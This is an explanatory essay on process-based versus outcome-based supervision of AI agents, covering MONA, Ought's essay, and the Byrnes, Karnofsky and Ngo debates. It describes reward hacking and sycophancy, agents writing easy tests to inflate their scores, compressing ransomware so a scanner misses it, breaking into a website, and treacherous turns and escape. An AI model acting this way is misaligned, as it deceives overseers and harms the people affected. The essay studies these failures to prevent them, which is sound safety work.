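# Process-based supervision of AI agents: its safety benefits and the cost of ignoring outcomes

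## Judging an agent's steps and judging its results

Process supervision is a way of training an AI system by rewarding it based on a judgement of the individual steps of its work. The alternative, outcome supervision, bases the reward on a measurement of how the whole task turned out. To train a coding agent on outcomes, a developer runs the finished program and rewards the agent if the program passes its tests. To train the same agent on process, the developer has a person or another model read each change the agent proposes and rate whether it is a sensible next step.

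The choice affects safety because measurements of final results are seldom perfect, and a system in training can learn to exploit their flaws. Supporters of process supervision hold that it removes the reward for doing so. Critics reply that steps that each look good can add up to work that is wrong as a whole, and that developers who see this happen will gradually return to training on results. The useful performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer training method is the method's competence cost, often called an alignment tax.

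An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions and can respond to the results of earlier ones. It might search the web, edit a file, run a program and then write to a customer. Developers build most current agents on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text. Reinforcement learning is one way to improve an agent. The agent attempts tasks many times, a scoring procedure gives its behaviour a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

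Designers can reward only what they can measure, so they may have to reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses essentially this definition and gives the example of chatbots trained partly on people's ratings, which are a proxy for good advice. Because people often like to hear that they are right, such a chatbot can become sycophantic and compliment a user's poor business plan when frank advice would be more useful. The paper distinguishes gaming from overfitting, which is a failure to carry lessons over to new situations. Gaming can occur even when a system carries its lessons over without error, because the fault is in the reward.

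Flattery is single-step gaming because it needs only one reply. Multi-step gaming achieves a high score only by combining two or more steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that is rewarded for total user satisfaction. It could first influence its users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, and later get high ratings for satisfying them.

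Here, a step is one unit of an agent's work that a step judge scores separately. It can be a line of reasoning, a click, or an hour of work that ends in a proposal. The step judge can be a person, a program, or a model. Researchers call a model trained for this job a process reward model.

### Ought's spectrum

The vocabulary of process and outcome owes much to Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay that places machine learning systems on a spectrum. Systems at the outcome end learn by end-to-end optimisation, in which a single signal about the final result adjusts every part of the system. Systems at the process end divide the task in a way that people can understand, and their reasoning steps are supervised directly.

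Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate the range from outcome-based to process-based systems with an adviser for business decisions. In the outcome-based version, a developer trains a neural network to make decisions about trades, product launches and hires, and scores it by business returns or some other long-term metric. Training then favours whatever looks good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating each action thoroughly before anyone takes it. An intermediate version also starts from actions that people chose in advance, but when several look about equally good, it picks among them by their predicted effect on long-term metrics. On its website, Ought calls the predictor in this version a "black box", meaning that people cannot follow how it reaches its forecasts.

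Ought expected most practical systems to fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based supervision. In the mixed adviser, for example, the predictor has little influence because a person has already found all the options acceptable, but the system still selects among them for results.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give examples of people trusting a process without checking its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, even though they had no record of earlier launches of the same telescope. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the age of the sediment around them. For some tasks, this is the only kind of trust available. The results of a thirty-year forecast or a change in public policy arrive too late, or are too ambiguous, to use for training. This was one of Ought's two main reasons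 for preferring process, and the other was that systems can game outcome measures.

The practical difficulty is decomposition, which means splitting a long task into smaller parts, each with a role that people can understand and judge separately. Ought's example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help. The work divides into clarifying the question, searching for studies, checking whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its subjects resemble the person asking, discarding those that fail, and summarising the rest. A human can demonstrate or grade any of these steps without waiting to see how the person fares. The designer can split the task, or the system can split it as it works, in which case the splitting becomes another subtask to judge.

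### What the phrase runs together

Two groups of researchers now use the phrase "process supervision" for different purposes. One group wants agents to learn faster. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a collection of human judgements on the steps of tool-using agents, describes the prevailing training methods as imitation of successful runs and reinforcement learning on outcomes. Both typically give feedback on a whole run at once, so if an agent takes forty actions and fails, a single low score doesn't show which action was to blame. Scoring each step helps with that, and these researchers don't object to computing the step scores from final results. The other group wants to stop training from rewarding strategies that nobody understands or would approve of, so it cares a great deal about where a step's score comes from.

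Process-based supervision is easier to understand as three decisions that a developer can make separately. The most obvious is whether to score each step or only the final result. Uesato and colleagues note that this decision arises for any sequence of actions, although the only actions in their experiments were lines of reasoning about school mathematics.

A judge can score a step on its merits, or wait to see what the step led to and score it on that. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who evaluates intermediate steps may be doing either. Both methods produce a score for each step, but a judge who waits for the consequences is still giving the agent feedback on the final result, divided among the steps.

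Foresight approval is a score for how useful a step seems for the rest of the task, given without seeing what the step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues allow the judge to base the score on extensive work, including the agent's own explanation, a prediction market or an entire research project, but not on direct observation of the consequences. In practice, how much the judge sees can vary. Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, has suggested that the judge of a computer-using agent should probably see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and should prevent some silly errors.

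The remaining decision is the credit horizon: how far ahead rewards count in favour of an earlier step during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning the horizon reaches to the end of the task. If $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, the algorithm credits that step with

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 leaves only $r_i$. That is a one-step credit horizon, and researchers call training of this kind myopic.

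Changing the horizon can change which behaviour training favours, even when the judge stays the same. Suppose an agent is preparing a product launch in three steps. If it starts by interviewing customers, the judge scores that step 5 and the next two steps 8 and 9. If it starts by drafting an attractive plan, the scores are 7, 4 and 4. With a one-step horizon, training favours the plan, 7 against 5. With a horizon that covers the whole task and no discount, it favours the interviews, 22 against 15. The longer horizon seems to give the better answer here, but the totals would be the same if the first step had raised the later scores by misleading the judge about the market, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases.

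An agent can receive a score for every step and still learn to plan for the total. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of language models that learn while interacting with their surroundings, defines its process reward as a discounted sum over the remaining steps. Under such a reward, an action with a poor score of its own can be the right one to take because the best behaviour depends on cumulative values. The study also proves that the behaviour with the highest total of step scores need not produce the best final result. They differ when the cumulative step scores rank actions in a different order from the outcome.

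Shah has called the choice between process and outcome feedback "semi-orthogonal" to the choice of whether to pass rewards back in time, and has stressed that process feedback is compatible with passing rewards back. "Semi" seems right, because a short credit horizon needs scores for individual steps. If the horizon is one step and the only score arrives at the end of the task, every step except the last earns nothing and the agent gets no guidance about how to begin. Farquhar and colleagues combined a one-step credit horizon with foresight approval in a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

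In Ought's essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun also suggest limiting the unexplained computation inside each component, which none of these three decisions covers. They use MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, to show why a tidy diagram of a system's parts isn't enough to understand it. One of MuZero's three networks looks like a model of the world, since it maps a state and an action to a future state. But training adjusted all three together to maximise expected reward, so the "world model" need not represent the world in a way a person could read. Stuhlmüller and Byun would prefer components that do only a small amount of opaque work and pass little uninterpretable information between them. A component with limited computing power and memory has less room for extensive knowledge that its supervisors can't see, and people are more likely to know what it does. They concede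 that this can only be partial, because training any neural network adjusts its inner parts to whatever makes the whole network perform well.

### Four practices under one name

Researchers have used "process-based supervision", or a similar phrase, for at least four practices. The table compares them on the three decisions.

| Practice | What earns a score | What the judge may look at | Credit horizon |
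|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels for mathematics | Each line of reasoning | The line in its context, often with the correct answer to hand | Varies; none where the labels serve only to rank finished solutions |
| Understood components | Each component's work on its subtask | How well the work fits the component's role | Local to the component |
| Approval | Each proposed action | The proposal and the case for it, usually before anyone carries it out | One step |
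| Step scores from final results | Each step | How attempts containing the step turned out | Usually the rest of the task |

When machine learning researchers talk about process-based supervision, most now mean step labels for mathematics. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. This was a step that stated something incorrect, or one after which the model could not reach the correct solution without undoing it. Every step before the mark counted as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels across 1,560 solutions. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected similar labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, 800,000 of them on 75,000 solutions. Their labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, and neutral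 covered cases such as a technically valid step that was a poor suggestion.

The two projects used their labels differently, and only one had a credit horizon. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model but did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities gave a score for the whole solution. (Three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score about 0.41.) The researchers then picked the highest-scoring solution out of many. "Process supervision" in their paper refers only to the training of the reward model. Uesato and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, and one of their variants treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the reward model selected the best, and the model continued from there. Further training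 on the selected steps then improved the model. This amounts to a one-step credit horizon, though the 2022 paper was mainly about how often models reach right answers by wrong reasoning.

The judges in this work had some information about outcomes. Uesato's annotators had the reference solution, and Lightman's labellers saw the correct answer on screen. This does little harm in mathematics, because knowing the correct answer is different from watching what an action did to the world, and a line of algebra cannot change the answer key.

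A process reward model for mathematics is a large neural network, and so is the system it judges. Labels on the written reasoning do not reveal what happens inside either network, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning. By contrast, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought describe process-based systems built from understood components. Each component has a role that makes sense apart from the overall objective, and developers optimise it for how well it fills that role. A question-answering system of this kind would have one network for turning questions into search queries, another for extracting relevant passages and another for condensing them. People would train each network separately, from demonstrations or feedback on its subtask alone.

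The approval tradition is older than either. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating, so Hugh usually does not need to rate anything. Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action it expects to bring about the goal, whether or not Hugh could see why. Arthur judges each action only by its own predicted rating, which is an early form of the one-step horizon. Christiano let the judge use more information than MONA does. Hugh might hypothetically have powerful computers, many assistants and "the benefit of hindsight", the last of which Farquhar and colleagues rule out.

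Most later versions of the idea come from Christiano. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that their essay contained almost no new ideas and credited any new ones mainly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Shah traces the idea behind MONA to the same two people. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took the idea mainly from Christiano and described it in August 2022 in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* In his account, the task changes from "accomplish X" to producing a plan for X that looks good to humans. The reward depends on whether the plan makes sense to them, regardless of how well it works. Karnofsky listed such systems separately from "myopic" ones, which optimise only for immediate results, so a short credit horizon was not yet explicitly part of the definition.

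A later comment thread, collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, makes the proposal more concrete. The agent acts in the world as well as writing plans, and most of its steps have no effect on training. Occasionally, at random, an auditor halts the agent, has it generate several alternative next steps, examines its reasoning closely and chooses the best alternative without knowing how any of them would turn out. Training then moves the agent towards the preferred step.

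The fourth practice computes scores for steps from final results. Its attraction is cost: human labels are expensive, while checking a final answer is often free. One common technique takes a partly finished solution, lets a model complete it many times, and scores the latest step by how often the completions end in the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) built its step labels automatically in this way and used the resulting judge both to select solutions and as a source of reward in reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues trained one of their judges even more simply, by giving every step in a solution the same label according to whether the final answer was right. (In school mathematics that judge's verdicts nevertheless agreed more with human step labels than with its own training labels, which the researchers thought might be peculiar to the subject.)

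Work on agents has adopted the same approach. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on dividing credit among the actions of long-running agents, describes hindsight methods that estimate, once a run is complete, how much each action contributed. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) bases all credit on the outcome and uses information about the steps only to divide that credit. An action that this information strongly supports gets more of the credit for a success or less of the blame for a failure.

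All of these practices are now called process supervision. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers human labels, automatic labels and models that infer step rewards from outcome feedback under a single heading. This grouping is reasonable for someone who wants denser feedback, but for someone worried about gaming it combines opposite approaches. Farquhar and colleagues exclude several of these automatic methods from MONA by name, because the scores depend on what happened after the step. The four practices in the table therefore differ more in what the judge may look at than in what earns a score, which is roughly the same for all four.

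### Five hours of thinking and one email

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, needed a long exchange with Karnofsky to work out what the proposal was, and in July 2023 he wrote up the result as *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (he added “MONA” to the title two years later). One case in the essay tests the definitions well. An agent thinks for five hours, during which nobody can see its thinking, and then proposes to send a particular email. An auditor scores how reasonable the proposal looks, without sending the email, and that score trains the agent. Is this process supervision?

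This still counts as process-based supervision under Karnofsky's version, provided that the agent had no internet access and no contact with people during the five hours. Training never assigns credit across a period in which the agent's actions affect the world. The email is scored before it has any effect, and the score adjusts only what the agent did since its previous proposal. If an email from last week made a supplier or the auditor more receptive, the agent gets no credit for that today. In the terms used above, the object of the score is a proposal, the judge sees no consequences, and the credit horizon is one step, which here lasts five hours.

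Under Ought's version, the case is doubtful at best, because five hours of invisible reasoning is a large amount of unexplained computation inside one component, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to limit. Byrnes at first assumed that every version must implicitly depend on such a limit. This was wrong about Karnofsky's version, though Byrnes thought it might be right about Ought's.

Byrnes explained the proviso about internet access with another example in the comment thread. Suppose the agent has unmonitored access while it prepares its first proposal for making a cheaper lidar sensor. It breaks into a website, reads a textbook on cutting manufacturing costs that it should have paid for, and writes a better proposal. The auditor sees only the proposal and gives it a high mark, so training rewards the break-in. Karnofsky disagreed that the whole approach comes down to confinement. He said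 one could restrict what the agent does while it generates alternatives for an audit and leave it free at other times. Either way, something has to keep the agent from acting on the world during the work covered by a single score, because otherwise that step contains a small outcome-trained task of its own.

Byrnes's complaint about the name follows from the same case. The sequence of proposals looks like a process, one understandable move after another, but each proposal is also a result that came out of a black box after five hours. Byrnes therefore wrote that calling the method process-based is "almost a shell game". When Karnofsky raised the case of an agent with ten years to produce a plan, Byrnes replied that it would be natural to call the agent's work over those years "process" and the plan "outcome", which is the reverse of the official usage. His complaint about the word is fair,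 because people who hear that a developer supervises an agent's process will suppose that the developer can see how the agent thinks, and Karnofsky's method does not require that.

Part of the trouble was that the word "step" is ambiguous. Byrnes asked whether an hour of brainstorming on a couch, followed by writing down a plan, is one step or thousands. A step could be all the work leading up to something a person can inspect, or it could be a piece of work too small and simple to involve any scheming. Byrnes suspected that the proposal sounded reassuring because of the second meaning but used only the first. Karnofsky said he did not intend the second meaning at all. He hoped, more modestly, that harmful behaviour might not develop if training never specifically rewarded it, even if the steps left room for it.

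Byrnes also tried putting everything on a single scale according to how long an agent works between inspections. Near one end, a person checks each fragment of a word that a language model prints. Towards the other end, an agent does whatever it thinks best for three days, and its owner then checks whether there is more money in the bank. Karnofsky agreed that the interval matters but held that it was a different distinction. In his view, supervision is process-based if the training update depends on whether Y seems a well-reasoned step towards X, rather than on whether X happened. Training on the bank balance would therefore still be outcome-based if the owner checked it after three minutes.

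Farquhar and colleagues later defined a step as ending when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could use in deciding what to do next. By this definition, an agent that thinks for five hours without outside input and then makes a proposal has taken one step, while an agent that browses for five hours has taken many. The definition doesn't set how long a step should be, but they advise making it the largest unit that the judge can evaluate accurately. Whether a judge can accurately evaluate a proposal based on five hours of unseen reasoning depends on how much of that reasoning the judge would have to reconstruct to tell a good proposal from one that merely reads well.

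## Why judging steps removes the reward for gaming results

The final measure of a task is a proxy for what the designers want, and a system that becomes good enough at raising it will find ways to do so that nobody wants. Training strengthens only the behaviour it rewards. If a judge scores each step before its consequences appear, and the algorithm passes no reward back from later steps, a step earns nothing for making later gaming possible. Training then does not teach the agent to prepare for such gaming, even if nobody would have recognised the preparations.

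### From a flawed measure to an unwanted strategy

Some tasks have a final measure that captures exactly what the designer wants. In chess and Go, the designer wants only a win, so a strange move that leads to one is a good move. Farquhar and colleagues note that even the video game StarCraft is less clear-cut, because people may assume unstated constraints, such as a limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. The problem is much worse in conversation and general computer use. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought observe that designers can't write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them". Designers use substitutes instead, which don't fully separate work that is good from work that seems good.

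When a measure substitutes for what people want, a strange strategy with a high score could be a discovery people had missed, or it could have led to a situation where the measure no longer works. Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can reliably tell the two apart.

A flaw in a measure does no harm if the agent never finds it, so the argument also depends on how strong the optimisation is. As a learning system explores more widely and its network can represent more complicated behaviour, the highest-scoring behaviour it finds tends to move away from what the designer intended. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that sufficiently strong optimisation will eventually lead an agent to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to get high evaluations than doing the work. This prediction is more plausible for capable agents on open-ended tasks than for weak agents on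 narrow ones.

The premise about credit matters because unwanted behaviour can build up gradually, as Byrnes describes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. An agent does something slightly manipulative, or acquires a little influence it shouldn't have, and nobody notices. This helps it do its task better, so training reinforces the behaviour. The next version does more of it, more skilfully and secretly, until people can no longer control the agent.

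Every round of this process depends on crediting an act for the result it improved. Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision prevents this by crediting only the work done since the previous proposal.

The claim that training strengthens only what it credits is an approximation. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its behaviour, so an update that makes one action more likely also changes how the network acts elsewhere. The most serious objections to the argument are based on this side effect.

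### The objectives in symbols

An agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that takes it from a situation to an action. Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a$ a possible action, $r$ the reward and $T$ the last step of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

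Here $\arg\max$ gives the action that makes the expression in brackets largest. That expression is the discounted total of current and later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the task might go if the agent keeps following $\pi$.

The objective of MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, has no sum over later steps:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

The term $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^{A}$ is the foresight approval. Developers don't need to calculate the two separately. Farquhar and colleagues used a single score for both in their experiments with language models.

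Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA can both produce an agent that acts with the future in mind. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the sum of rewards over time, so an early action gains credit if high rewards tend to follow it, even if nobody understands how it led to them. In MONA, the foresight comes from the judge, so an action gains credit for its future effects only if the judge can see why those effects would be useful. The agent might understand a cleverer, more opaque strategy, but it would earn no extra reward for carrying it out and would probably have to give up some reward on the way.

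Farquhar and colleagues state this formally in terms of control incentives (Theorem 3.1). An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher on its objective by setting that quantity directly. According to the theorem, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every state and reward from the current step to the end of the task, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the current step's state, immediate reward and approval.

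The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. The agent has a control incentive over a quantity exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward that its objective counts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on. Each state affects a reward that counts, so there is a path through all of them. A MONA agent's action affects the world in the same way, but its objective excludes later rewards, so no path leads from its action through a later state to a reward that counts.

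The theorem follows almost immediately from the two objectives, so it is most useful for showing what the argument assumes. It assumes that the approval for a step does not depend on later states. If the judge waits to see what happened, the diagram needs an arrow from those later states to the approval, and the control incentive over them returns. The agent also still has a control incentive over the approval itself, so it can gain by misleading the judge within a single step. Finally, the theorem describes an objective, and a network trained on that objective may have learned something else.

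### Easy tests and thorough tests

Suppose an agent receives a description of a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. The agent writes a set of tests for the program, then writes the program itself. A judge checks that each test is correct, but not whether the tests together cover the hard cases. The program's score depends on how many of the agent's own tests it passes.

The agent can write thorough tests, with many kinds of triangle, or easy ones that use only isosceles triangles. Each easy test is correct, so both sets score 0.9. The agent's program then scores 0.6 if the tests were thorough and 1.0 if they were easy, because a program that always answers "yes" passes every easy test.

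| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the choice of tests, ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Credit for the choice of tests, one-step horizon | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same with 0.1 approval for thoroughness, ordinary training | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| The same with 0.1 approval for thoroughness, one-step horizon | 1.0 | 0.9 |

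In ordinary training without a discount, easy tests score 1.9 against 1.5 for the alternative, even though the resulting program is useless. With a one-step credit horizon, where each step is credited only with its own reward, both options score 0.9. The judge still can't detect the trick, but training no longer pushes the agent towards it.

A tie still gives the agent no reason to prefer good work, so which tests it writes depends on chance and on the habits it had before this training. This is why MONA needs foresight approval. If the judge adds 0.1 for thoroughness, the one-step agent prefers thorough tests by 1.0 to 0.9, and any bonus above zero would be enough. Under ordinary training with the same bonus, the agent still prefers the easy tests, by 1.9 to 1.6. The bonus would have to exceed the 0.4 that the agent gains later by gaming. A developer could deliberately set such a bonus only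 if they knew that the trick existed and roughly how much reward it added.

Farquhar and colleagues trained language models on a task of this kind, with different weights on the two scores. They argue that adding step scores to ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't by itself prevent gaming, because the combination rewards a process that looks good and gets a high final score. The agent in the example meets both conditions, since its tests are all correct.

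The one-step horizon affects only which tests the agent writes. Writing the program is the last step, so both kinds of training reward any program that passes the existing tests. An agent that has accidentally written easy tests will learn to exploit them under either method.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out multi-step gaming. The first step might happen to look best at the time, and the agent could then exploit it. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for such steps, because a scheme that works over a long period in the real world is hard to find by luck.

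They lack a guarantee for another reason too. The credit horizon can be set anywhere from a single step to the whole task. They think that, as a rule of thumb, each extra step increases both reward and gaming, but they construct a three-step problem in which this fails. An agent with a one-step horizon takes the best path, for a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent can happen upon a good long-term strategy, and by the same reasoning it can happen upon a long-term form of gaming.

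### Why nobody has to notice the gaming

Most protection against gaming depends on somebody noticing it. Developers see an agent misbehave and change the reward function so that it no longer rewards the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching, and say it requires developers to recognise that the behaviour is bad, find a repair that doesn't break the agent, and be able to take the old version out of service, all before the behaviour causes serious damage. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought these assumptions were reasonable for the systems of the day but expected them to fail as agents learned strategies that people couldn't follow.

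An automatic monitor can help developers notice more, but penalising an agent during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm can teach the agent to evade it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to make money by operating a computer and discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware. A simple scanner finds the malicious code in the outgoing messages. If ordinary reinforcement learning penalises each alarm, the agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the scheme or by compressing the code so that the scanner misses it. Compressing the code earns more reward because the agent keeps the profits. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

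Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for compression from the later profits. Compression gains approval only if the judge considers it a useful step, and a judge who has never thought about compressed malware has no reason to prefer it. This reasoning works best when compressing and sending are separate steps. If the agent does both in one step, and the score for that step includes the scanner's penalty, even a one-step horizon can reward compression. This is single-step gaming, which Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to prevent.

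The MONA paper compares the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight, which is research on helping people judge work they could not evaluate unaided, is meant to widen the beam, while MONA is meant to keep the agent inside it. In the example of the tests, nobody has to look for tricks with easy triangles. The judge only has to avoid scoring easy tests higher than thorough ones.

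That is a weaker requirement than detection, but a judge can still fail it. A judge who gives short, simple tests 0.95 because they are more readable pushes the one-step agent towards writing them. The failure is more systematic if the judge answers "how useful is this step?" by predicting the later score. A very good predictor would expect the program to score 1.0 after easy tests and 0.6 after thorough ones. Adding those predictions to the 0.9 for the tests gives 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, the same totals as in ordinary training.

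Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the optimal behaviour if the approval for each action equals the reward that an optimal agent would go on to collect. They present this as evidence that the method can in principle perform well. But when the reward is flawed, the optimal behaviour includes gaming it, so this ideal approval would bring all of the gaming back. To avoid this, the approval has to reflect a judgement about whether a step helps with the real task people want done, and not only a forecast of the measured reward.

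### Ngo's case against myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues cite a sceptical essay by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Ngo's starting point is that a one-step credit horizon makes less difference than it seems to. Suppose a judge gives approval $M(s,a)$ to action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. A developer can then define a reward

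$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

which is the approval for this action minus the discounted best approval available at the next step. An agent that maximises the total of $R$ over the whole task will choose the same actions as an agent that maximises $M$ one step at a time.

In the constructed example with the 0.1 bonus, thorough tests have an approval of 1.0 and easy tests 0.9. The best score available at the next step is 0.6 after thorough tests and 1.0 after easy tests. Without a discount, the conversion subtracts these later scores from the approvals, which leaves rewards of 0.4 and −0.1 for the tests. Adding back the scores for the program gives totals of 1.0 and 0.9, so an agent with a long horizon prefers thorough tests by the same margin as the one-step agent.

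Ngo concludes that the same kinds of thinking lead to high scores under both training methods. If the approval reflects long-term value, an agent can benefit from working out the long-term effects of its actions, so it may not be short-sighted even though training only counts the approval for the current step.

Rohin Shah accepted this point in reply to Ngo, years before the MONA paper appeared. He saw little reason to convert approval into a long-horizon reward, since the judge has already divided the credit among the steps and the conversion makes the agent work out that division again. The conversion also requires an estimate of the best score available after every step, which one-step training doesn't need.

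Shah's main defence of approval was that a small error in it is unlikely to make a catastrophic strategy optimal, since the judge would have to approve of the steps towards catastrophe. A small error in a reward for results can make one optimal, because acquiring power and resources helps with almost any simple goal. An agent rewarded for berries might find it worthwhile to take over the world to collect more of them, but a judge who saw an agent start to do this would disapprove.

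Ngo answered that a judge who approves of actions because they should lead to more berries will also approve of gaining the means to collect berries. He added that a judge who can recognise an unacceptable grab for power could equally penalise it under an ordinary reward. He and Shah traced much of their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people often do, relying on habit and learned rules of thumb. Ngo expected that for capable agents with new strategies, approval would amount to predicting outcomes and rating them.

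Shah's defence seems stronger where the harmful step is recognisable when the agent proposes it than where each step is a reasonable means to an approved end and only their combination is objectionable. Even in the second case, the MONA objective doesn't reward the agent for finding that combination, which is an advantage over rewarding results, provided the judge's approval doesn't track the combined payoff.

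Ngo also described how later manipulation could influence the score for an earlier step, even though the judge sees no consequences. In this example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To decide whether the opening paragraph is promising, the judge tries to predict the paragraphs that follow. If the prediction is detailed enough, the judge in effect reads the propaganda, is swayed by it, and gives the opening a higher score. Ngo argues that a judge who can't predict in such detail also can't reward honest plans that depend on detail, such as making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it.

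The safest form of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe avoids this problem. The judge asks how a person would finish the task from here and whether the proposed step would help that person, without predicting the agent's own later work. But their main experiments used a less restrictive form, in which the judge assumes that the agent will carry on. They expect this form to often be the better choice, because people can evaluate plans that they could not carry out themselves. It leaves some room for Ngo's novelist if the judge's imagination is vivid enough.

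### Goals that training never rewarded

Ngo also questioned where dangerous behaviour would come from. Even basic precautions make the code that calculates an agent's reward hard to reach, so an agent is unlikely to find it through random exploration. An agent that did tamper with the code would probably have meant to. In that case, the intention came before any reward for tampering, so withholding the reward would not have prevented that intention.

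Byrnes similarly distinguishes two failures at opposite ends of a spectrum. One is the gradual process described above, in which training repeatedly reinforces power-seeking that nobody has noticed. He thinks Karnofsky's method solves this problem. The other is sudden betrayal, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. An AI system behaves well throughout its training, with no power-seeking for anyone to reward or punish, and then acts against its developers when it sees a chance to succeed. Karnofsky's method was not meant to prevent this.

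Byrnes expects betrayal to come from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system acquires a goal that agreed with the reward during training but leads to different behaviour in new circumstances. He describes a way that long-term goals could form even when training uses a one-step horizon. He grants that such training would penalise an agent for openly giving up approval now for the sake of something later, but in his account long-term goals could form without that sacrifice.

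An agent that wants approval for its next proposal has to predict what the auditor will think of it. The auditor's opinion depends partly on what the auditor expects the proposal to lead to, which has some connection with what would really happen. The agent's own expectations about the future therefore help it predict its score. Byrnes thinks that because these expectations correlate with reward, the agent will probably come to want some of the outcomes it foresees. One-step training reinforces those wants as long as they lead the agent to make proposals the auditor likes. But they could lead it to favor proposals the auditor wouldn't like when it meets an opportunity unlike anything in its training, such as a real chance to escape. A capable agent might succeed at the first attempt, before a penalty could correct it.

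Byrnes adds that long periods of unseen thinking would give such an agent the abilities it needed. If the agent works for an hour before each proposal, training rewards it for planning ahead during that hour, inventing its own methods, recognising what it doesn't know and imagining in detail how the auditor will react. He would worry much less about betrayal if each period contained very little hidden computation, but he doubts the agent could then do much useful work.

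His forecast assumes that future AI systems will learn a model of the world and plan with it by reinforcement learning, roughly as he thinks the human brain does. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. His argument that predicting an auditor could lead a system to want particular futures is a series of plausible steps, not an experimental finding.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond its training episodes, which could motivate it to deceive its developers. A short credit horizon removes one source of this pressure. But Carlsmith also counts short episodes designed to produce long-term optimisation as training of this kind, and MONA's foresight approval rewards an agent for choosing steps that help in the long run. A short horizon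 also doesn't guarantee that the model's goals will be short-term. In one of his examples, a model that learns to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes could still end up wanting as many as possible over all time.

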